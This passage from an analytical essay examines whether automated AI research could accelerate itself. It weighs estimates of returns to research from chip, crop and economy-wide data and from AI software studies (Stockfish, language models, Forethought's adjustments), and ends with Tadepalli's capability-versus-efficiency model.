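How much harder the work became depends on both the rise in research and how much chips improved. Over those 43 years, the transistor count doubled 21.5 times, growing by a factor of about 3 million. The 18-fold rise in research is only 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, which corresponds to returns to research (r) of about 5.

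Each doubling was only slightly harder than the one before. If each takes 14.4 per cent more research than the last, the increases compound to 18-fold after 21.5 doublings. In Jones's equation this makes β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, about 0.2, the lowest positive value that Bloom and colleagues found. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because companies were hiring so many researchers and achieving so many doublings. Bloom and colleagues think companies kept spending more because almost every other industry wanted better chips.

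The extra researchers still mattered. A β of 0.2 implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the transistor count would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of 3 million-fold, and the latest doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

The 18-fold figure depends on which research is counted. Other ways of dividing up the spending of companies that make many products give increases from 8-fold (r of about 7) to 26-fold (r of about 4.6). For Intel alone the increase is 347-fold and r is about 2.5, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so much of its increase came from taking a larger share of the work. Bloom and colleagues assume no duplication of effort (λ = 1). A lower λ would reduce β in proportion and leave r unchanged.

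The choice of scale matters more. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, each doubling of research would have produced 2.5 doublings of usefulness instead of five.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Progress in most other fields got harder much faster. The table shows how many times output doubles for each doubling of research, calculated from the paper's estimates of β. The crop figures include research on seeds and on protecting plants from pests and weeds.

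| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | Doublings of output per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 |
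| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.29 |

Cotton was an exception. Research on it rose only 1.7-fold, and research productivity increased slightly. For corn, the result depends heavily on which research is counted. If only research on better seeds is included, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 52-fold.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the whole economy halved about every 13 years. They measured technology there by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. Among companies listed on the stock market, where they used measures such as growth in sales, research productivity fell by around 10 per cent a year.

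Life expectancy in the United States has risen by a steady 1.8 years a decade since 1950 rather than by a steady percentage, so Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier before it gets harder.

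The number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend from 1970 to 2014, while the research effort behind them rose ninefold. These results don't give a value of β to compare with the others, because counts of drugs and years of life aren't percentage improvements.

The fields in the table fall on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If AIs did all the research, progress would speed up sharply if AI efficiency improved as chips did, and slow down sharply if it improved as corn yields did. The general finding that ideas get harder to find is consistent with both outcomes, so it can't replace a measurement of AI research itself.

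### Ideas and growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, which assumes that a given flow of ideas always produces the same growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tested that assumption in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026) by counting patents. They matched US patents to census records of American companies from 1977 to 2021, including the many that aren't listed on the stock market.

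Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. Early on, a company that spent 1 per cent more on research obtained about 0.26 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained 0.48 per cent more. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship didn't weaken. But the part of growth that patents don't explain declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from each other's ideas, and note that regulation and market structure also affect growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

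These objections are strongest against the figure for the whole economy, where many things besides research affect growth. They matter less for chips, because Bloom and colleagues counted transistors directly. Patents also vary in how much progress they represent, so an industry could obtain more patents per dollar every year while each doubling of its technology took more research than the last.

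Fort and colleagues also object that β is supposed to be a constant, yet Bloom and colleagues need a different value for each industry and can fit any record by adjusting it. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use one of these values for AI, since the positive estimates range from 0.2 to 7.2.

### Corporations as self-improving minds

Naam's second line of evidence is corporations. He argued that they are minds far more capable than any person and already work on improving themselves, yet none has had a runaway increase in ability. His favourite example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. It also wrote better design software and ran it on the new processors to help design the next generation. Yet the time for each doubling stayed roughly constant.

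If better computers help an engineer do more, the benefit appears in the chip data as higher research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues note about help from discoveries in other fields. The increase of 14 per cent per doubling therefore already reflects the help engineers got from better chips and software. That help was too small to offset the growing difficulty, so the industry had to keep adding people. Naam is right that a feedback loop existed and didn't accelerate out of control.

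But the loop gave the engineers better tools without making them think faster. Intel couldn't copy its best designer, and a new engineer takes more than 20 years to raise and educate. If Intel's processors had been able to run AIs that did the engineers' work, each new generation of chips could have provided more researchers or faster ones.

If AIs did all the research on chips, and their number rose in proportion to the transistor count, each doubling would provide twice as many researchers, while the next doubling would take only 14 per cent more work. Each doubling would therefore take 0.57 times as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the endless series would take less than five. Delays in building factories would prevent this, as would duplication of work severe enough to cancel the benefit of extra researchers. But research that progressed steadily with a growing human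 workforce would accelerate with AI researchers, even if it got harder at the same rate.

Naam could reply that corporations do add minds by hiring, and that a company with ten times as many staff is rarely ten times as inventive. Copies of an AI might also duplicate each other's work. How far hiring resembles copying an AI depends on why inventiveness grows more slowly than staff numbers. One explanation on the blog Slate Star Codex is that a few exceptional people make nearly all the progress in a field. Five geniuses and five competent colleagues would then achieve as much as five geniuses and 500,000 competent colleagues.

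If that is even partly true, the 18-fold rise in chip research overstates how much useful effort increased, and therefore how quickly ideas got harder to find. Weighting researchers by pay doesn't fully solve the problem, because the extra colleagues still draw salaries. Hiring would also be a poor guide to the effects of copying, since a company that ran copies of its best researcher would be adding the people who contribute most.

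### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites falling research productivity as evidence against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Like Jones, he compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish get harder to catch. Drug companies obtained more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

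Thorstad allows that AI researchers might cope better with the growing amount a researcher has to know. But he argues that the shortage of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents", because any competent researcher makes the easy ones first. Even a small increase in difficulty would become very large if repeated over many rounds of self-improvement.

This is a good argument that β is above zero, and most models of an intelligence explosion already assume that it is. But gains in the researchers' ability would compound too. If each round makes the next one 14 per cent harder, the work is about 14 times as hard after 20 rounds. If each round also makes the researchers 10 per cent more productive, they are 6.7 times as productive by then, and progress has slowed. If it makes them 20 per cent more productive, they are 38 times as productive, and progress has sped up. Thorstad acknowledges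 in a footnote that AIs might have advantages such as greater intelligence, but explains that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, so it doesn't show which of these two cases would occur.

Thorstad also uses Moore's law against Bostrom's illustration of a very fast takeoff, in which constant outside effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months. Bostrom described that rate as roughly in line with the past, but Thorstad correctly replies that effort on chips was far from constant. He concludes that resistance to improvement was rising, whereas Bostrom's model requires it to fall.

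That conclusion depends on the units. Bostrom defined resistance as the effort needed for one more unit of ability, whereas the 18-fold figure is the rise in effort needed for one more doubling. By 2014, chip makers were adding about 3 million times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971, with 18 times the research, so the research needed for each added transistor had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. On this measure, resistance fell almost as quickly as Bostrom assumed, and his equation would still produce an explosion.

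Thorstad's second objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If each doubling of transistors adds only one point of intelligence, resistance does rise, by about 14 per cent a point. But on that scale we would also need to know how much more design work a mind does with each extra point, and the history of chips doesn't show that.

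### Researchers whose brains stayed the same

People gained enormously from agriculture, science and computers, and reinvested much of what they gained. But Yudkowsky pointed out that they couldn't use any of it to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic methods by which their brains work. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he argued that its growth should be much faster than anything in the human record.

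He contrasted this with a view he tentatively attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. On that view, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their gains, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Replacing brains with silicon is no reason to expect a different pattern, although growth might speed up as AI labour gets cheaper. Naam's argument about corporations is a smaller version of the same idea, and Yudkowsky's reply applies to both.

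His account of the first nuclear pile shows how a record can mislead when part of the process changes. About 0.6 per cent of the pile's neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. Waiting for these neutrons kept the doubling time at two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied at the same rate, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, knew this from the physics, and couldn't have learned it by extending a graph of the pile's earlier output. Human research also has slow steps, such as training people and building factories, and an AI that improved its own software could avoid some of them.

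Yudkowsky's reply shows that the human record leaves something out, but not that the omission is large. Faster or larger artificial brains might do only slightly more research, in which case the growing difficulty would still outweigh the gain. The reply is also a little too strong, because human researchers did improve in some ways. They got more education, better instruments and, eventually, computers, and the data already include the benefits.

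Some of the measured difficulty may also come from human limitations. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams were growing. He took this as a sign that people need more and more training to reach the edge of a field. An AI could copy what its predecessor had learned instead of spending decades in education, so difficulty might rise more slowly for AIs than it did for people. Thorstad's distinction between problems and agents is therefore less clear than he suggests, though he is surely right that the easy discoveries run out for everyone.

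Records like these can measure how quickly difficulty grows for one kind of researcher, because the number of researchers changes a lot while their abilities change much less. To learn how much more a smarter researcher achieves, we would have to compare researchers of different ability working on the same problem. Bloom and colleagues had to assume an answer even within the human range. They weighted researchers by pay, which treats someone who earns twice as much as doing twice as much research.

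## Estimates from the history of AI software

AI research has a short record. Since about 2012, the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen steeply, while the number of researchers has risen. Several groups have used these two trends to estimate r, the returns to research, for AI software. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, and nearly all of their ranges include the threshold of 1.

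### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method needs only the growth rate of efficiency and the growth rate of research input. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of efficiency, g_A, is

g_A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If g_A is steady, L^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. That means λ × g_L = β × g_A, where g_L is the growth rate of research input, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_L

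Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every year. In three years, efficiency doubles four times and the number of researchers three times, so r is 4/3, or about 1.33. The same kind of calculation gave the earlier figure of 5 for computer chips.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates. It can fail badly when growth isn't steady. If a laboratory kept the same 100 researchers for five years and efficiency doubled, the method would divide by zero and give an infinite r, even if each improvement had been much harder than the last. If the laboratory then hired 100 more people, a calculation made the following week would underestimate r, because the new staff wouldn't have had time to discover anything.

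A different problem arises when two quantities both grow steadily, because we can calculate the ratio of their growth rates whether or not one causes the other. For example, we could divide the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of coffee sales, but the result wouldn't show that coffee sales make AI more efficient.

Erdil and colleagues had this problem when they reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used for the whole US economy. Research input and productivity had risen so closely together (their correlation was 0.974) that 67 years of data were only about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would be. Their ratio was easier to estimate, at about 0.25, but only by assuming that research had some effect. The data alone couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research made no difference.

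That assumption is easy to accept for AI, since algorithms don't improve by themselves. It is harder to be confident that a particular count of people or papers is the right measure of research. Even if it is, the method gives only the ratio of λ to β, not the difference between them, which determines how sharply progress would speed up or slow down.

### The chess program Stockfish

The most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains between 2013 and 2024 into computing power. By their formula, a gain of about 99 Elo points equals a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the program's computing time would add about as many points.

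Epoch AI measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the true value is above 1. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, and gives it more weight than its estimates for other fields because the data are better.

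Even these data have gaps. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. That technique came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so the count of Stockfish tests leaves out the research behind one of its largest gains. Each test also uses computer time, so the count partly measures computing power instead of people's work.

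### Fields with a single growth rate

In other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate for efficiency over several years. They measured research input by the number of different authors who published relevant work. Their statistical method starts with a wide range of possible exponents and gives more weight to those that fit the observed growth. With only one observation, much of the original range remains plausible, and nobody can check whether Jones's equation fits the field.

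Anson Ho, one of the three authors, later made similar estimates with the economist Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They counted papers instead of authors and added language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents. The table shows the results before any adjustment. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as a budget.

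| Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Authors | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
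| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Language models are the most relevant field, and the only one whose whole range is above 1. But the estimates measure different kinds of efficiency. The chess estimate is about the computing power needed to run a program, which determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. The estimates for vision and language are about the computing power needed for training, and the one for reinforcement learning is about how much practice an AI needs. More efficient training can help a laboratory build a more capable AI, but it doesn't necessarily let the laboratory run more AIs.

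### Forethought's adjustments

These are estimates of how quickly human researchers improved particular kinds of software while their computers also improved. Forethought adjusted them both upward and downward to apply them to AIs working with a fixed number of chips.

In the 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and added a rough one for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. A slightly different selection of algorithms could have produced a much lower value, because nearly half of the algorithm families in the underlying study hardly improved at all and the median sits close to the edge of that group.

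Eth and Davidson then raised their estimates, perhaps by a factor of up to two, to account for techniques that improve an AI after its main training or make it run faster. They allowed up to another factor of two for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would no longer be growing.

In their later paper for Forethought, the source of the simulation described earlier, Davidson and Tom Houlden started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and made the adjustments one at a time.

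| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also makes AIs more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | AIs also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers stop getting larger computers that make new kinds of algorithm practical | 1.7 |
| Reduce by 30 per cent | Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

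Some of these numbers are based on data. The first is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months as computers grew, while OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months for reaching a fixed level of performance. The 30 per cent reduction follows from assuming that r falls evenly to zero over the ten tenfold improvements left before software reaches its limits, and that about three of them happen by 2030. The factor of 1.45, the reduction by a quarter and the final range of 0.4 to 3.6 are judgements. Davidson and Houlden set the range by dividing and multiplying the central value by three.

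The adjustments nearly cancel out, taking r from 1.4 to 1.2, but each is large enough to change the conclusion. Without the first adjustment, r would be about 0.6 (1.4 × 1.45 × 0.75 × 9/16 × 0.7). Without the factor of 9/16, it would be about 2.1 (3 × 0.7). We should therefore read the central value of 1.2, which is slightly above the threshold, as a summary of Davidson and Houlden's judgement about several separate questions rather than as a measurement.

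### Who counts as a researcher

Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count as research. Suppose efficiency doubles four times while the number of people working on the leading language models rises from 100 to 1,600 and the number in AI research as a whole rises from 10,000 to 40,000. Efficiency has then doubled once for each doubling of the narrow group, which gives an r of 1, and twice for each doubling of the broad group, which gives an r of 2. Erdil and colleagues point out that this difference is greatest in new fields, where a narrow group can grow quickly from a small start.

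Neither group is clearly the right one to count. Language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and much of that idea came from work on computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work, but including all vision papers would add many that are unrelated to language. Bloom and colleagues gave up on a similar case, the falling price of light, because they couldn't decide which research to include when generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

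Ho and Whitfill think that leaving out universities probably makes the estimate of r too low. Staff and computing power have grown faster at AI companies than at universities, so a broader measure would show research input growing more slowly for the same progress. They also acknowledge that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful if nobody has tested them on the largest AIs, which is a reason to keep the measure narrow.

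As with chips, headcount overstates the growth in research effort if later recruits are less productive. Spending can overstate it too, because a company that doubles its budget may have to pay more for the same talent. Both mistakes make r look too low, but ignoring the growth in computing power makes r look too high.

### The contribution of computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and each year they have had far more computing power for this. If we credit all the progress to the researchers, we overestimate what extra researchers, human or AI, would achieve with a fixed number of chips.

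Ho and Whitfill tried to separate the contributions of computing and staff using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight and staff one third, in line with each one's share of research spending. The reasoning is that a well-run company would shift money between the two until an extra dollar on either bought the same progress, and each one's share of spending would then equal its elasticity.

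With these weights, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96. That figure assumes that computing power grows along with the workforce. If computing power is fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows, only their third of the weight contributes to the feedback, so r falls to a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to their other estimates, which lowers the central value for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and for vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Only the top of the range for language models, at 1.07, stays above the threshold.

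The reduction is much larger than the quarter that Forethought subtracted for the same reason. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown as fast as the supply of computing power, so companies haven't been able to do more of these experiments each year. If so, growth in computing power explains less of past progress than it seems to. But their simulation halves the effect of extra researchers because experiments also need computing power. That assumption would at least halve r under Ho and Whitfill's method if computing power had grown as fast as staff.

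Both sides assume a simple formula in which more researchers can always partly make up for a lack of computing power. If they can't, adding researchers beyond a certain point achieves very little, whatever the historical value of r.

### Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency

The calculation for OpenAI used a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and that figure is also in doubt. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026, compares the published estimates for language models. Their central values range from a threefold to about a 20-fold gain per year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

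One way to estimate the gain is to measure how much less computing power later models needed to reach a given level of ability. Few models have exactly the same ability, and companies often keep secret how much computing power they used, so a single pair of models can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the computing power. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise about 240 million-fold.

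The alternative is to fit an equation relating ability, computing power and time to a larger set of models. This makes better use of the data but needs stronger assumptions. When Ho and others published such an equation in 2024, they assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or much too low. Both approaches also depend on test scores, which companies can raise by training for the tests, and neither fully captures improvements made after the main training. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but thinks that efficiency is probably rising several-fold each year, because different methods give estimates of roughly that size.

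The next table shows how r changes with the yearly gain, using the same growth in staff and computing at OpenAI.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r when computing power grows too | r with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Ho writes that moving from a threefold to a tenfold annual gain in efficiency should raise estimates of r "several-fold". Under the growth-ratio method, it only doubles them, because a threefold gain is 1.6 doublings a year and a tenfold gain is 3.3. If computing power is fixed and Ho and Whitfill's weights are used, efficiency would have to rise more than 30-fold a year for r to exceed 1. That is within Ho's range but well above the best guess.

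### How much of the progress came from data

A tenfold gain every year is hard to reconcile with how the algorithms have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ in many ways, but according to Epoch AI's article, these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of a million.

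Ho thinks that much of the gain came from better training data. Developers once trained language models on largely unsorted text from the web. They now filter it, adjust the mixture of sources and add text written by other AIs for the tasks they care about. They also pay for practice environments in which an AI can attempt a task and have its work checked. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Better data would also help to explain why AIs kept improving over the following year even though the computing used to train them grew little. (Ho's other explanation is that some algorithms save more as training runs get larger, so part of the measured progress came from larger runs and not from new ideas.)

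If data matter this much, the estimates of r leave out an important input. Staff numbers, computing budgets and paper counts don't include what companies paid outside experts to write examples and check answers. If that spending grew faster than the inputs researchers counted, the true r is lower than the estimates.

Some of the gains would also help the feedback loop less than the efficiency figures suggest. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took only 3 per cent as much computing to train, a gain of about five doublings in training efficiency. But it was only 40 per cent smaller, so the same chips could run perhaps 1.7 times as many copies, less than one doubling. The training figure also excludes the computing used to train the larger model, without which the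 smaller one would have needed more computing to learn as much.

Progress from data could still be self-sustaining if AIs took over the work of producing the data. An AI company might then have a fast-growing supply of good data even with fixed computing power. AIs can already filter text, write problems and check solutions, and Ho and Whitfill mention better practice environments as another possibility. But if the best data depend on human experts, part of the historical trend comes from work that AIs couldn't easily take over.

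### Whether more history would help

Ho and Whitfill conclude that little more can be learned from existing data of this kind. Better records could reduce some of the errors, but they wouldn't separate the effects of people and computing power while companies keep increasing both together. Ho and Whitfill want controlled experiments because the effects of each would be clearer if one changed and the other didn't.

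They also object to Jones's equation itself. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. After automation, the number of AI researchers could multiply many times within a few years. Even a precisely measured value of r that fits the first situation may not fit the second.

The LessWrong post *an apple picking model for ai r and d* agrees that the data and models are poor, but is more pessimistic about replacing them with experiments in the near term. It argues that experiments with AIs that can do only part of the research would show diminishing returns even if full automation would not. The historical record has a similar limitation, because people did the work that the AIs couldn't.

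Others still use the estimates because they have nothing better. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes 1.25 as its standard value of r for software, citing Erdil and colleagues. It allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in β. If that range extends by the same factor above and below the standard value of β, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4, almost the same range as Davidson and Houlden's. This is a reasonable use of weak evidence, provided that readers of the model's forecasts also see the range.

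The estimates rule out the possibility that AI software has been as hard to improve as corn yields, which have an r of about 0.2. With an r that low, software efficiency could have risen as it did only if research input had grown enormously faster than any of the counts show. Naam's square law, which sets the difficulty exponent at 2, corresponds to an r of 0.5 if the output exponent is 1. Every central estimate made while computing power was growing is higher than that. Naam had intelligence in mind, and this comparison uses software efficiency in its place, but it is the closest test the data allow.

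With computing power fixed, the evidence is much less clear. The central values run from 0.32, using Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, to Forethought's 1.2, a range that includes both Naam's 0.5 and 1. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how far past progress depended on growing computing power, and about how much to adjust for improvements that the efficiency data miss. In the Epoch AI article, Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing power would prevent a software-only explosion, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

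## Smarter AI researchers versus more of them

Estimates of r mostly measure how quickly AI gets cheaper, not how quickly it gets smarter. In the standard model, the AI version of Jones's equation, a smarter AI counts only as some number of extra copies. Naam asked about smarter minds, so the model applies to that question only if enough weaker researchers can always replace a better one.

Karthik Tadepalli rejects that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and proposes a model in which AIs can improve in two separate ways.

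### Capability and efficiency

In this model, AI research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, checking results and choosing what to study next. People can do all of them, and capability is the share that AIs can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on the tasks AIs can do. Because the number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed, efficiency determines how much AI labour a laboratory has.

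The tasks are complementary, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how much it makes up. If σ is 0, the most neglected task limits the whole project. If σ is 1 or more, enough work on the automated tasks can overcome any shortage elsewhere. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from *GATE*.

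The table applies Tadepalli's formula with that value. It gives total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone, assuming the laboratory divides its people and computing power optimally between tasks.

| Share of tasks AIs can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
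| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AIs can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour, from 10 to 1,000 times the human amount, raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When some work becomes much more productive, the work that hasn't improved limits total output.

Capability can't replace efficiency either. With AI labour at 10 times the human amount, raising capability from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing to output. The AIs can do more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to cover all of it, so output stays at 11, the sum of human labour (1) and AI labour (10).

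The last column shows the most that a laboratory could achieve at each level of capability, however cheap its AIs became. The formula for this ceiling is

ceiling = human labour / (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the ceiling about sixfold. Part of the gain comes from concentrating the same people on fewer tasks, and the rest comes because plentiful AI work partly makes up for what people can't get done.

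Tadepalli then asks how quickly each limit rises as research accumulates. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. They are r applied to the cost of running AIs instead of training them. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for each such doubling of research input. Acceleration sustains itself only if both are above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.

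If efficiency returns are 3 and capability returns are 0.8, AI labour becomes abundant, but the remaining human tasks increasingly hold research back. If the values are swapped, AIs eventually do nearly everything, but there are too few of them to keep up with the growing difficulty. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's original model, where progress can't keep growing exponentially without more researchers.

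These conditions apply to the long run, and progress could still speed up a great deal before then. If a laboratory had 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, raising capability from 50 to 90 per cent would increase its output from 5.8 to 207, even if efficiency returns were below 1.

### Using time horizons to measure automation

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AIs can do. Tadepalli therefore infers the change in capability from time horizons, which the non-profit METR has measured on 228 tasks, mostly in software. Tadepalli assumes that longer tasks are harder, and that an AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. The automated share of research is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

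That share depends on how working hours divide between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length reduces the share of hours in still longer tasks by the same factor. The exponent that sets this factor is 1.31 in the baseline, which comes from METR's timings of tasks that skilled people completed. Since 2 to the power −1.31 is about 0.4, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. If people still have to do half the work, one doubling reduces their share to 20 per cent, the next to 8 per cent and a third to about 3 per cent.

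The time horizon of the best AIs has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Some of this growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if computing power were fixed. Using an earlier estimate, Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software and counts only that part.

### The baseline and the simulations

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the natural logarithms of the unrounded figures, 0.92/0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

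On the same logarithmic scale, time horizons grow by 1.93 a year. Multiplying this by the software share (0.46) and the Pareto exponent (1.31) gives 1.16, the rate at which better software shrinks the human-only share. The share therefore falls by more than two thirds every year. The break-even rate is (1 − σ) times the growth of research input, or about 0.34. Capability returns are the ratio of these two rates, about 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

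If these figures are right, they almost reverse Naam's worry. AIs have been taking over harder work much faster than the loop requires, but they may not get cheaper quickly enough. The acceleration would also be weak. Once efficiency is the limit, returns of 1.07 mean that each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent, so it would have to double about 14 times before AI was improving twice as fast.

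Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The more reliable result is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of simulations.

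The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it would remove 45 per cent of the variation in whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all five other inputs. When the simulations are ranked by efficiency progress, both conditions held in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth.

The baseline rate is a weighted average of four estimates. The table shows what efficiency returns would have been if Tadepalli had used each estimate alone.

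| Evidence | Yearly gain | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running AIs at a fixed score on a science test, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Improvements to language models that help equally at every size | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

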